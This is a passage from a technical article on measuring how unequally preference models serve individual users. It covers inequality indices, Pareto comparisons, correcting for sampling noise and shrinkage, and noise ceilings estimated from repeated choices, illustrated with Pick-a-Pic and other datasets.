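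In this example, both versions rank model A as less equal. The two versions can also disagree, as Gowaikar and colleagues' results for generated images show. Gowaikar and colleagues' formulas use error, but they calculated the indices for images and street views from accuracy. The table compares PickScore with CLIP, the model it was built on, for users whose choices appeared in PickScore's training data. The last row follows from the identity above.

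| | CLIP | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 46.9% | 60.0% |
| Largest gap (points) | 100 | 100 |
| Standard deviation (points) | 29.1 | 29.3 |
| Kuznets ratio of accuracies | 28.1 | 8.1 |
| Gini coefficient of accuracies | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Gini coefficient of errors | 0.16 | 0.21 |

Training on people's choices made the model more equal if we look at accuracy and less equal if we look at error. The standard deviation hardly changed, so nearly all the movement in the Gini coefficients comes from the average they are divided by. (Much of the spread itself is probably chance, because it falls sharply when the test leaves out users with few comparisons.)

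The printed Gini coefficients are also probably too small. With an average accuracy of 60 per cent and a Kuznets ratio of 8.1, the coefficient must be at least 0.17, but the paper reports 0.14. Gowaikar and colleagues describe the coefficient as the area between the line of equality and the Lorenz curve, which plots the share of the total that goes to the lowest-ranked users, but it is twice that area. If they calculated the area itself, every coefficient is half what it should be, and comparisons between models still hold.

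Health economists have studied this problem for decades, since they can count either the people who are vaccinated or the people who are not. Permanyer, Seth and Yalonetzky (2025), in *Inequality Measurement for Bounded Variables*, suggest dividing inequality by the most that is possible at the same average. With error between 0 and 1, the standard deviation becomes

$$\mathrm{SD}^* = \frac{\mathrm{SD}}{\sqrt{\bar{E}(1-\bar{E})}}$$

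The result is the same whether it is computed from error or accuracy. It reaches 1 when the model is always right for some users and always wrong for the rest, like the shared model that served 70 users perfectly and 30 not at all. It is 0.26 for model A and 0.06 for model B. This measure is a reasonable choice for comparing datasets with very different average errors, but the plain standard deviation is easier to understand when comparing two models on the same users.

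### The Atkinson index can favour the best-served

The economist Anthony Atkinson designed an index that makes the moral judgment explicit. For incomes, the idea is to find the amount that, if everyone received it, would be as good for society as the actual unequal distribution. The index is the percentage by which this amount falls short of the average, so an index of 0.1 means that society would give up 10 per cent of its income to have the rest shared equally. A parameter ε sets how strongly society dislikes inequality. Gowaikar and colleagues apply the same formula to errors:

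$$A_\varepsilon = 1 - \frac{1}{\bar{E}}\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_u E_u^{\,1-\varepsilon}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}}$$

At ε = 1, the second factor becomes the geometric mean of the errors. As ε grows, it approaches the lowest value in the distribution. The lowest income belongs to the poorest person, but the lowest error belongs to the *best-served* user. Raising ε therefore shifts attention towards the wrong end of the distribution. The effect is visible in the equivalent error, the second factor in the formula, which the index compares with the average:

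| ε | Equivalent error, model A | Equivalent error, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.0% | 29.4% |
| 1 | 29.3% | 29.3% |
| 2 | 28.1% | 29.2% |
| No upper limit | 25.0% | 28.0% |

With no aversion to inequality, model B has the lower equivalent error. The more averse to inequality the evaluator claims to be, the better model A looks, because A serves frequent users best. Yet A is still less equal on the index itself, at 0.056 against 0.004 for B when ε is 1. Sheriff and Maguire (2013), in *Ranking Distributions of Environmental Outcomes Across Population Groups*, argue that anyone who rejects an index's implied ranking of outcomes should not use that index to measure inequality either.

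They faced the same problem with pollution, and their solution is to change the sign of the parameter:

$$A^{-}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\bar{E}}\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_u E_u^{\,1+\alpha}\right)^{\frac{1}{1+\alpha}} - 1$$

Large errors now count for more as α grows. The equivalent error is the average error at α = 0 and approaches the worst-served user's error as α increases without limit. At α = 1, the equivalent error is 33.2 per cent for model A and 29.5 per cent for model B, and the index is 0.072 for A and 0.005 for B. An evaluator with this degree of aversion would accept an average error 7.2 per cent higher than model A's (33.2 per cent instead of 31.0) if every user had the same error.

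Another solution is to apply the original index to accuracy, where the lowest value does belong to the worst-served user. Gowaikar and colleagues did this for images, and got the highest possible value of 1 because at least one user had an accuracy of zero. Neither version gives consistent results for error and accuracy. Sheriff and Maguire recommend the Kolm–Pollak index for that purpose. Its equivalent error is

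$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_u e^{\kappa E_u}\right)$$

where κ again sets the aversion to inequality. With κ = 3, the values are 33.5 per cent for model A and 29.5 for model B, and starting from accuracy gives exactly 100 minus these figures.

### Equality through larger errors

A model can serve users equally by serving them all badly. A coin toss has an expected accuracy of 50 per cent for every user, so it would score as perfectly equal on all these measures. Gowaikar and colleagues' street-view models came close to a coin toss. Across five training methods, average accuracy was between 50.2 and 52.0 per cent, with largest gaps of 6.6 to 7.8 points. Inequality was higher on the qualities the model predicted best, such as how oppressive a place looked. Gowaikar and colleagues read this as a possible trade-off between accuracy and equality, but a model that has learned almost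 nothing can hardly serve anyone unusually well.

The issue is clearer in their test on jokes. They used a public dataset in which people rated 100 jokes from −10 to 10, and kept 1,000 people who had rated every joke and whose ratings were especially varied. The model predicted a single rating per joke for everyone. Before training, they rescaled each person's ratings in one of three ways. Min–max scaling and normalisation both put the ratings between −1 and 1. The third method, Mehestan, also stretches and shifts each person's ratings to bring them into line with other people's. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) designed it in *Robust Sparse Voting* to combine votes from people who use scales differently.

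| Squared error | Min–max | Normalisation | Mehestan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| Largest gap | 0.78 | 0.76 | 2.19 |
| Standard deviation | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Kuznets ratio | 4.84 | 4.81 | 2.81 |

The Gini coefficient and the Kuznets ratio improved with Mehestan, and Gowaikar and colleagues suggest that methods like it may be fairer. But the mean error more than tripled, and so did the error at the top of the distribution. When ε is infinite, the Atkinson index is one minus the ratio of the lowest error to the mean. The index was 0.96 with normalisation and 0.67 with Mehestan. (The 2025 paper prints 9.6 and 6.7, but the 2024 version by Gowaikar and colleagues shows that these are in tenths.) The best-served person's error therefore rose from about 0.01 to 0.29. Adding the largest gap gives the worst-served person's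 error, which rose from about 0.77 to 2.48. The relative measures improved because errors grew by a larger factor for the best-served people than for the worst-served.

Taken at face value, this is levelling down, in which people become more equal because the better off lose. Harper and colleagues warn that inequality figures can be used to argue for such changes, such as exposing richer neighbourhoods to more pollution. They therefore want analysts to report the level of harm as well. Philosophers raise levelling down as an objection to valuing equality for its own sake. Prioritarianism, which holds that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is, seems to avoid the objection, although PhilPapers' *Priority and Prioritarianism* notes that philosophers contest this.

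But the joke errors may not be comparable. Squared error depends on the units of the ratings, and Mehestan gives each person different units. Allouah and colleagues first convert each person's scores to a scale from 0 to 1, then apply

$$\hat{\theta}_{ua} = s_u\tilde{\theta}_{ua} + \tau_u$$

where θ̃ is user u's converted score for item a, s_u is a personal stretching factor and τ_u a personal shift. If ratings and predictions both became 1.8 times as large for everyone, the mean squared error would more than triple without the model predicting any joke better or worse.

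The personal factors can also lower the Gini coefficient by themselves. Suppose a model predicts zero for every joke, and two people's ratings average zero with variances of 0.1 and 0.4, so their mean squared errors are also 0.1 and 0.4. If a method multiplies the first person's ratings by 3 and the second's by 2 to match their scales more closely, the errors become 0.9 and 1.6.

| | Before stretching | After stretching |
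|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Largest gap | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.30 | 0.14 |

The pattern matches the joke results, even though the model makes the same useless prediction before and after. The published figures therefore don't show whether Mehestan made predictions worse or whether it made them fairer. Gowaikar and colleagues could find out by converting the predictions back to each person's original scale, or by counting how often the model puts two jokes in the wrong order for each person.

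There is better evidence of a trade-off within a single training run, where the units stay the same. As training went on, the mean error fell while the maximum error and the Gini coefficient rose. These changes were only a few per cent, but the rise in the maximum error means the model became worse for at least one person while improving on average.

### Pareto improvements

A change from one model to another is a Pareto improvement if it makes no user worse off and at least one user better off:

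$$E_u(\text{new}) \le E_u(\text{old}) \text{ for every } u, \quad \text{and} \quad E_v(\text{new}) < E_v(\text{old}) \text{ for some } v$$

Neither model is a Pareto improvement on the other. Moving from model A to model B raises the error of the 80 frequent users by 3 points each and lowers the error of the 20 occasional users by 20 points each. The evaluator has to decide whether the gains justify the losses. The gains total 400 points and the losses 240, so model B has the lower average error, and it is also better for the worst-served users. If B had lowered the occasional users' error by less than 12 points each, A would have had the lower average error, but B would still have been better for the worst-served fifth.

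A developer who can tell the two kinds of user apart can use model A for frequent users and model B for occasional ones, which is a Pareto improvement over using either model for everyone.

| | Model A | Model B | A for frequent users, B for occasional |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-averaged error | 31.0% | 29.4% | 27.0% |
| Mean error of the worst-served fifth | 55% | 35% | 35% |
| Standard deviation (points) | 12.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
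| Gini coefficient of errors | 0.155 | 0.038 | 0.059 |

Compared with model B, the combination lowers the error for 80 people and raises it for nobody, yet the standard deviation and the Gini coefficient rise. An evaluator who chose the model with the lowest Gini coefficient would therefore reject the combination. One who applied Rawls's principle would not reject it, because the worst-served users are no worse off.

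*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) applies the Pareto test to groups of users, which is less strict than applying it to individuals. If 15 people in a group of 20 gain 10 points each and the other 5 lose 6 each, the group gains 6 points on average and passes the test, even though 5 people are worse off. But if the test is applied to individuals in a large sample, almost no change would pass, because someone's measured error will almost always rise by chance. It is more useful to report the share of users whose error rises and by how much.

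### Figures to report together

An evaluator comparing two preference models needs only a few of these measures:

1. The user-averaged error, so that nobody can mistake levelling down for progress.
2. The mean error of the worst-served fifth, or of the worst-served tenth if there are enough users with enough comparisons.
3. The standard deviation in percentage points, which is the same for error and accuracy.
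4. The change for each user between the two models, summarised as the number of users who gain and lose and the average size of each. From model A to model B, 20 users gain 20 points and 80 lose 3.

A chart of every user's error, sorted from lowest to highest, is worth adding because the same standard deviation can come from a few very badly served users or from a gradual increase in error across users. The maximum error can be labeled on the chart, with the number of comparisons used to calculate it.

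The Gini coefficient and the Kuznets ratio are mainly useful for comparison with published results. Anyone who reports them should say whether they used error or accuracy, and give the average so readers can convert the Gini coefficient from one to the other. Squared errors also have to be in the same units for every user before any measure of spread means much.

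## Separating real differences between users from chance

The inequality measures described above reflect chance as well as real differences between users. Suppose a preference model has a true accuracy of 65 per cent for each of 1,000 users, where true accuracy is the share it would get right over an unlimited number of comparisons. An evaluator tests it on 15 comparisons from each user, the median number of held-out pairs per user when Eldagla and colleagues worked with PRISM.

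On average, 113 users will score below 50 per cent because the model, by chance, predicts seven or fewer of their 15 choices. Another 173 will score 80 per cent or higher. The worst-served fifth will have a mean error of 52 per cent and the best-served fifth 18 per cent, which gives a Kuznets ratio of 2.9. Model A, which actually served occasional users much worse, had a ratio of only 2.2.

### The standard error for one user

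The standard error is the typical distance between a measured value and the true one. For a user with n_u independent comparisons, it is

$$\mathrm{SE}_u = \sqrt{\frac{E_u(1-E_u)}{n_u}}$$

and it is the same for error and accuracy. With a true accuracy of 65 per cent and 15 comparisons, it is 12.3 points.

| Test comparisons per user | Standard error | Users out of 1,000 who score below 50% by chance |
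|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21.3 points | 235 |
| 15 | 12.3 points | 113 |
| 50 | 6.7 points | 10 |
| 150 | 3.9 points | fewer than 1 |

Evaluators often report a 95 per cent interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured value. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true accuracies and found that these intervals are too narrow for small samples. Even with 100 questions, they contained the true value only 92.5 per cent of the time. If a model predicts all 15 of a user's choices, the interval has no width at all. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval instead:

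$$\frac{\hat{E}_u + \frac{z^2}{2n_u} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{E}_u(1-\hat{E}_u)}{n_u} + \frac{z^2}{4n_u^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n_u}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

This gives an accuracy between 80 and 100 per cent for the user with 15 correct predictions out of 15, between 20 and 64 per cent for a user with 6 out of 15, and between 33 and 48 per cent for one with 60 out of 150.

The interval for 6 out of 15 just excludes 65 per cent, but 42 of the 1,000 equally served users would score 6 or lower by chance. An evaluator who looks for low scores among all users has to allow for the number of users checked, as in tests of many groups.

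When two models judge the same comparisons, the evaluator should calculate the difference on each comparison before averaging. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that this lowers the standard error whenever the models tend to get the same questions wrong. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference between the models for one user is 12 points with 15 comparisons, compared with 17 if the evaluator treats the results as unrelated.

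### Splitting the observed variance

Although 15 comparisons say little about one person, results from many people can show how much of the spread is real. Let S² be the variance of the measured errors, B the variance of the true errors between users, as before, and V_u the square of the standard error for user u. Then on average

$$S^2 = B + \frac{1}{m}\sum_u V_u$$

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, derive this for a model's performance across demographic groups, and the algebra is the same for users. They also show that chance inflates the gap between the highest and lowest values, their ratio, the average deviation from the mean and the generalised entropy index. The variance is the convenient one to correct, because the excess has a simple formula that the evaluator can subtract:

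$$\hat{B} = \max\left(0,\; S^2 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_u \frac{\hat{E}_u(1-\hat{E}_u)}{n_u-1}\right)$$

Lum and colleagues divide by n_u, which makes little difference for their simulated groups of 50. With 15 comparisons per user, this would leave 7 per cent of the sampling variance in the result. Dividing by n_u − 1 removes the remaining variance, but users with a single comparison have to be left out because n_u − 1 is then zero.

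Without the correction, a developer would greatly underestimate how much models A and B differ in inequality between users. Their true standard deviations are 12.0 and 2.8 points. But frequent users supplied only 50 comparisons each and occasional users only 10, so the evaluator would typically observe standard deviations of about 15.0 points for model A and 9.3 for model B. Chance increases the apparent inequality of model A by a quarter and more than triples that of model B.

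Raj used the same subtraction to estimate the variance of PRISM users' slopes and offsets. A more complex statistical model gave estimates that differed by 3.5 per cent for the slopes and 11.1 per cent for the offsets, so the simple method lost little accuracy on this data.

Two comparisons per user can be enough to detect that a model's accuracy differs between users, if there are enough users. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) explains why with the example of coins tossed twice each. If the model's true accuracy is 65 per cent for every user, it will get both comparisons wrong for 12.25 per cent of them. If its accuracy is 50 per cent for half the users and 80 per cent for the other half, the average is still 65 per cent, but it will get both wrong for 14.5 per cent. The difference of 2.25 percentage points equals the variance in accuracy between users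 (0.15² = 0.0225). With 10,000 users, an evaluator could easily detect this difference but could not tell which users belong to which half.

### Pick-a-Pic with and without lightly tested users

Gowaikar and colleagues reported results on generated images for all users and for only those with more than 20 test comparisons. The last column below is the standard deviation that remains after subtracting the chance variance for 20 independent comparisons. "Known" users are those whose choices appeared in PickScore's training data.

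| | Kuznets ratio, all users | Kuznets ratio, over 20 | SD, all users | SD, over 20 | SD after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore, known users | 8.13 | 2.38 | 29.3 | 18.5 | 15.1 |
| CLIP, known users | 28.09 | 3.51 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 16.8 |
| PickScore, new users | 9.31 | 2.12 | 30.4 | 17.1 | 13.3 |
| CLIP, new users | 26.22 | 3.22 | 31.3 | 18.6 | 14.8 |

The ratios for all users are close to meaningless. If PickScore's true accuracy were 60 per cent for every user, the ratio would be 10 with two comparisons per user and 4.4 with three, so chance alone could produce its measured ratio of 8.13. CLIP's ratio is 28 mostly because measured accuracy is close to zero for the worst-served fifth of users, which can easily happen by chance when a user has only one or two comparisons.

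The filtered figures look more reliable. For known users, PickScore's standard deviation of 18.5 points is well above the 10.6 that chance alone would produce with 20 independent comparisons per user. Subtracting the chance variance leaves a standard deviation of 15.1 points, which would underestimate the real differences between users because everyone in the filtered group had more than 20 comparisons. The filter also changes who is in the sample, since PickScore is more accurate for people who supply many comparisons, so the fall in the ratio from 8.13 to 2.38 is not purely a reduction in noise.

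The weak point is the assumption that the comparisons are independent. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, built the test set from 500 prompts, each written by a different user. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Pick-a-Pic (v1)* lists 14,073 comparisons in the full test set, or about 28 per prompt, so each person's test accuracy appears to rest on a single prompt. The comparisons also overlap, because the website kept the winning image on screen and replaced only the loser. If a user loves an image that PickScore scores poorly, the image can win ten times in a row, and one misjudgment then counts as ten errors.

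A modest correlation among the outcomes for one prompt would be enough to produce the entire 18.5 points. The correlation needed is about 0.11 with 20 comparisons per user, rising to 0.15 with a very large number. Because each person has only one prompt, no analysis of this test set can determine whether that correlation comes from the user or from the prompt. Gowaikar and colleagues' figures are therefore compatible with either large differences between users or none.

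*Personalize at Test Time* (2026) took the 631 users with the most comparisons in Pick-a-Pic's training set and held out 50 comparisons from each. If those comparisons were independent, the standard error for each user would fall to about 7 points. This is a better basis for measuring individual users, but it covers only the most prolific ones.

### Comparisons from the same conversation

Because pairs from one conversation overlap, as we saw, a model that gets one wrong is more likely to get the next one wrong. Survey statisticians measure the effect with a formula by Leslie Kish, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, uses for repeated test items:

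$$\text{design effect} = 1 + \rho(k-1)$$

Here k is the number of comparisons per conversation and ρ is the correlation between two outcomes in the same conversation. Dividing the number of comparisons by the design effect gives the number of independent comparisons that would be equally informative. If a user's 15 comparisons come from three conversations of five, and ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1.8. The 15 comparisons are then as informative as about eight independent ones, and the standard error rises from 12.3 to 16.5 points.

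Ignoring this dependence makes users appear unequally served even after the variance correction. For 1,000 equally served users with conversations like these, the formula for independent comparisons would subtract too little variance, and the evaluator would report a "true" standard deviation of 11 points instead of zero.

An evaluator can avoid estimating ρ by randomly splitting each user's conversations into two halves and measuring the error in each. Chance affects the two halves independently, so the covariance between their errors, taken across users, estimates B. This requires at least two conversations per user, preferably on different subjects, which Pick-a-Pic's test set does not provide.

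### Shrinking one user's estimate

Once the evaluator knows how much users really differ, that knowledge can improve the estimate for each person. A user who scores 40 per cent on 15 comparisons may be badly served or may have been unlucky. If most people have a true accuracy near 65 per cent, bad luck is at least part of the explanation. Shrinkage combines the user's own result with the population average:

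$$\tilde{E}_u = \omega_u\hat{E}_u + (1-\omega_u)\bar{E}, \qquad \omega_u = \frac{B}{B+V_u}$$

The weight ω_u is near 1 when the user has a lot of data or when users differ a lot, and near 0 when the user's result is mostly noise. The same formula works for accuracy. It is best to calculate V_u from the population average, as Ē(1 − Ē)/n_u. If the evaluator used each user's own result instead, a user with 15 correct predictions out of 15 would have a V_u of zero and therefore no shrinkage.

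Suppose the average accuracy is 65 per cent, the true standard deviation between users is 8 points, and the user scores 40 per cent.

| | 15 comparisons | 150 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| V_u = 0.65 × 0.35 / n_u | 0.0152 | 0.0015 |
| ω_u = 0.0064 / (0.0064 + V_u) | 0.297 | 0.808 |
| Estimated accuracy | 0.297 × 40 + 0.703 × 65 ≈ 58% | 0.808 × 40 + 0.192 × 65 ≈ 45% |

With these values, the population average carries as much weight as 36 comparisons from the user.

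The evaluator can calculate an interval for each user's true accuracy by assuming that these accuracies follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. Bowyer and colleagues use this method for questions that come in clusters, and in their simulations it was the only one that gave correct intervals at every sample size. For the user who scores 40 per cent, the 95 per cent interval is about 44 to 71 per cent with 15 comparisons, and 38 to 52 per cent with 150. The probability that this user's true accuracy is below 50 per cent is 14 per cent with 15 comparisons and 93 per cent with 150.

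A list of low scores can be very misleading. Under the same assumptions, about 154 out of 1,000 such users with 15 comparisons each would score below 50 per cent, but only about 35 would have a true accuracy that low.

Shrunken estimates are unsuitable for describing the spread between users because they understate it. With 15 comparisons, their standard deviation is 4.4 points, compared with 8 for the true values and 14.5 for the raw scores. The square root of B̂ is the right figure to report for the spread.

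### The person shrinkage can hide

Shrinkage lowers the average squared error over all users, but it makes the estimates for some unusual users less accurate. If the model is right only 40 per cent of the time for someone, an estimate of 58 per cent makes a serious failure look like a slightly disappointing result. The formula discounts the evidence of that failure because fewer than two users in 1,000 in the example would be served so badly. This reasoning treats the person as a random draw from the population in the data, so it is poorly justified for someone whose background or tastes are almost absent from that population.

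Shrinkage can also hide how badly a model serves a whole group. Model A's accuracy is 45 per cent for occasional users, who have 10 comparisons each, and the average for everyone is 69. Shrinking towards 69 would put the typical occasional user at 59 per cent and the typical frequent user at 74, reducing the gap between them from 30 points to about 14. Estimates for users with the least data shrink the most, and here those are also the users the model serves worst. The evaluator can avoid this by shrinking each user's estimate towards the average for users with a similar amount of data, but this only helps with differences the evaluator has thought to look for.

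Evaluators can best answer the objection by publishing the raw score and an interval alongside the shrunken estimate. An entry such as "6 of 15 correct, estimate 58 per cent, interval 44 to 71" shows that the evaluator has not ruled out a bad result. Raw scores alone would not protect a badly served user much better, because they would also label many users as badly served who were merely unlucky.

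More comparisons can help show which low scores are due to chance, and only some users need to supply them. Raising every user in the example from 15 comparisons to 150 would take 135,000 new ones, but raising only the 154 who scored below 50 per cent would take about 21,000. The evaluator should judge those 154 on the new comparisons alone, or on all their comparisons with shrinkage, because they were selected for low scores that are partly due to chance. The follow-up would still miss about two in five of the users with a true accuracy below one half, because those users scored above 50 per cent on their first 15 comparisons by chance. The evaluator could estimate how many it missed by following up a random sample of the other users.

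### Resampling by user

The 100 people in the example with models A and B are of interest mainly because they stand for other users. If an evaluator treats those 100 as the entire population, model A's user-averaged accuracy has a standard error of 0.89 points. If they are a random sample from a larger population, it is about 1.5 points, because a different sample would contain different people. For pooled accuracy, Miller gives a formula that allows for this, known as the clustered standard error:

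$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_u\Big[\sum_i (s_{ui}-\bar{s})\Big]^2}$$

Here s_ui is 1 if the model predicts comparison i from user u correctly and 0 otherwise, and s̄ is the average of s_ui over all N comparisons. Miller applied the formula to language-model tests in which several questions concern the same passage of text. On one of these tests, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

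Measures such as the error of the worst-served tenth have no convenient formula for their uncertainty, so evaluators use the bootstrap. They draw m users at random from the m in the data, allowing repeats, and keep every comparison from each user drawn. They then recalculate the measure, repeat the process a few thousand times, and report the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results. Raj resampled 4,000 times for the 8.6 per cent reduction in rating error and, with a small adjustment, obtained an interval of 7.6 to 9.4 per cent. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, includes a function that resamples whole clusters in this way.

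Resampling comparisons within each user overstates measures of spread, such as the variance in accuracy between users, because each resample adds sampling noise to the noise already in the data. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 people with the same true accuracy and resampled people within each group. In 1,000 repetitions, none of the 95 per cent intervals for the variance contained the true value of zero, even after one subtraction of the sampling variance. Correcting for both sources of noise raised the share of intervals containing zero to 99.7 per cent. When the groups' true accuracies differed, the intervals contained the true variance 15 per cent of the time without any correction, 68 per cent with one and 95 per cent with both.

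Drawing whole users avoids adding noise a second time, since each person's record stays unchanged. The double correction is still useful when the people tested are the only people of interest, such as the 40 employees who will use a company's internal system.

Neither approach is reliable with only a few users. *GYROval* cites a rough minimum of 50 clusters and reports that with 11 to 20, tests meant to raise a false alarm 5 per cent of the time do so 8 to 12 per cent of the time.

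### The worst-served tenth and the maximum

Choosing the users with the highest measured errors also selects for bad luck. In the population with an average error of 35 per cent and a true standard deviation of 8 points, 15 comparisons each would produce these figures:

| | Mean error |
|---|---|
| Worst tenth by measured error, as measured | 61% |
| The same people, on new comparisons | 43% |
| The tenth who are truly worst served | 49% |

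The measured figure overstates by 12 points how badly the model serves the worst-served tenth of users. Retesting the users who measured worst gives a figure that is too low, because that group includes some users who were only unlucky and misses some of the truly worst-served users, who were lucky in the first test.

An evaluator can estimate the error for the worst-served tenth of users in two ways. The first is to pick the worst tenth using half of each user's conversations and measure their error on the other half, which gives a figure that, on average, cannot exceed the true one. The second is to estimate the error directly by fitting a distribution to all users' results and calculating the mean of its worst tenth. For a normal distribution this is Ē + 1.75√B, or 49 per cent here. Recalculating this mean for each bootstrap sample of users would give an interval of roughly 47 to 51 per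 cent with 1,000 users, and 38 to 55 per cent with 100.

These intervals assume that the fitted curve has the right shape. A second population could have the same average and standard deviation, but an error of 70 per cent for the worst-served twentieth of users and 33 per cent for the rest. Under the normal curve, the worst-served twentieth has an error of 52 per cent. With two comparisons per user, the two populations would produce the same results on average, so even a million users would not distinguish them. Tian and colleagues prove that, in general, t comparisons per user reveal only the average of the true rates, the average of their squares, and so on up to the power t. The difference becomes visible with 15 comparisons per user, when about 27 out of 1,000 users in the second population would have four or fewer correct predictions, against 11 in the first.

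Evaluators can therefore estimate the shape instead of assuming it. Tian and colleagues look for a distribution that matches those averages. With enough users, their method's error shrinks in proportion to 1/t, while the error from plotting the measured rates shrinks in proportion to 1/√t. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (2019) proves that choosing the distribution that makes the observed counts most likely also achieves the 1/t rate when t is small compared with the logarithm of the number of users.

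No such repair works for the maximum error. Among 100 users with a true accuracy of 65 per cent and 15 comparisons each, the lowest measured accuracy will typically be 33 per cent. Among 1,000 such users, it will usually be 27 per cent or less, so testing more users makes the same model look worse. The bootstrap cannot give a sensible interval for the maximum error either, because about 63 per cent of resamples include the user with the highest error and return exactly the observed maximum, and the rest can only return something lower.

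### A procedure and rough sample sizes

1. For each user, count the test comparisons and the separate conversations or prompts they come from.
2. Calculate the observed variance of the users' errors and estimate the true variance from split halves, or by subtraction if the comparisons are independent.
3. Resample whole users to put an interval on the average error, the true standard deviation and the error of the worst-served tenth. If the estimate of the true variance is zero, report the upper end of its interval, because zero may only mean too little data.
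4. Repeat the analysis for users with more than 20 and more than 50 comparisons, and report how their average error differs from everyone else's.
5. For any individual, give the raw count, the shrunken estimate and its interval.
6. Collect new comparisons from users whose error may be high, and from a random sample of the others.

The table assumes independent comparisons, an average error of 35 per cent and a true standard deviation of 8 points. "Within" refers to a 95 per cent interval.

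| Goal | Users | Test comparisons from each |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, within 3 points | 90 | 15 |
| True standard deviation, within about 2 points | 100 | 50 |
| True standard deviation, within about 1 point | 1,000 | 15 |
| Error of the worst-served tenth, within about 2 points, if the shape is known | 1,000 | 15 |
| One user's error, within 10 points | 1 | 90 |
| One user's error, within 5 points | 1 | 350 |
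| An 80% chance of detecting that a user named in advance has an accuracy of 50%, not 65% | 1 | 80 |

For goals that concern one user, the number of comparisons should be multiplied by the design effect. In the example with five comparisons per conversation, 90 would become about 160, spread over 32 conversations. Even the users with the most data in Eldagla and colleagues' sample from Community Alignment have fewer test comparisons than that. Only 37 of the 200 users had at least 250 pairs, and holding out a fifth of 250 leaves 50 for the test.

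## Telling unusual preferences from inconsistent answers

When a model gets a third of someone's choices wrong, it may be missing that person's stable preferences, or the person may have few stable preferences. All three users in the earlier decomposition had an error of 33 per cent, but Ana and Ben gave their primary choice 90 per cent of the time and Cleo only 70 per cent. Evaluators can ask people the same question twice, since they cannot observe primary choices directly. They can also test whether a model fitted to one person predicts that person's choices better than a model fitted to others.

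### From repeated choices to a noise ceiling

Suppose a user gives their primary choice with probability c each time they see a pair, independently of what they chose before. The user repeats a choice by giving the primary choice both times or departing from it both times, so the rate of repeat agreement is

$$a = c^2 + (1-c)^2$$

No model can do better than always predicting the primary choice, which is right with probability c. Solving for c gives the noise ceiling:

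$$c = \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

If a user makes the same choice 80 per cent of the time when asked again, the ceiling on a model's accuracy in predicting that user's choices is (1 + √0.6)/2, or about 89 per cent. The ceiling is higher than the agreement rate because a repeat compares two noisy answers, while a prediction is checked against only one.

| Repeat agreement | 95% | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% |
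|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise ceiling | 97% | 95% | 89% | 82% | 72% | 50% |

Ana and Ben would make the same choice 82 per cent of the time when shown a pair again, and Cleo would do so 58 per cent of the time, so repeating pairs would distinguish Cleo from the other two.

The formula is exact only if a user is equally consistent on every pair. Otherwise, 89 per cent is an upper limit. A user who is certain about 60 per cent of pairs and chooses at random on the rest also repeats 80 per cent of choices, but no model could predict more than 80 per cent of them. Let x = 2c − 1 for each pair. Repeat agreement determines the average of x², which is 2a − 1, but the ceiling depends on the average of x. Because x lies between 0 and 1, its average is at least 2a − 1 and at most √(2a − 1). The ceiling therefore lies between a and the value in the table. The same limits apply when an evaluator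 pools repeats from people who differ in consistency.

A user's repeated answers can also depend on the earlier ones. If a user remembers and copies the earlier choice on 30 per cent of the repeats, an observed agreement of 80 per cent corresponds to 71 per cent without memory, and the ceiling on a model's accuracy falls from 89 to 83 per cent. Someone who always picks the answer on the left will seem perfectly consistent unless the evaluator swaps the order. A genuine change of mind lowers agreement and so looks like noise, although a model with recent data might have predicted both choices.

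A few repeated items also give only a rough estimate of one person's consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 per cent of items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator and at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. That is enough to spot someone who answers almost at random. But if a user makes the same choice on 16 of 20 repeated items, the 95 per cent interval for the agreement rate runs from 58 to 92 per cent, and the corresponding ceiling from 70 to 96 per cent. Even with 80 matches out of 100, the ceiling could be anywhere from about 82 to 93 per cent. An evaluator with 20 repeats per person should therefore shrink each person's agreement rate towards the average, as with per-user error.

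### A repeat test after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a direct test of this kind. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One answer in each pair used personal information about the participant, and the other did not. The researchers chose pairs in which this information made a substantial difference. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

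| Strength of the original preference | Same answer preferred again | Agreement | Implied ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 71% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 85% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 80% |

The last column uses the formula above, so it gives upper limits if consistency varies within a row. The difference between slight and strong preferences is plausible, but with so few comparisons it could be due to chance. Participants may also have reversed their choices less often than the agreement rates suggest, because a change to "about the same" counted as a disagreement.

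The paper's own preference model correctly predicted 72.8 per cent of strong preferences. If the ceiling is 85 per cent, the model can improve by only about 12 points, not the 27 that separate it from 100 per cent. Ten people are too few to estimate the ceiling precisely, but the test suggests that even people judging answers to their own questions often change their minds within days.

### Conflicting scores on similar prompts

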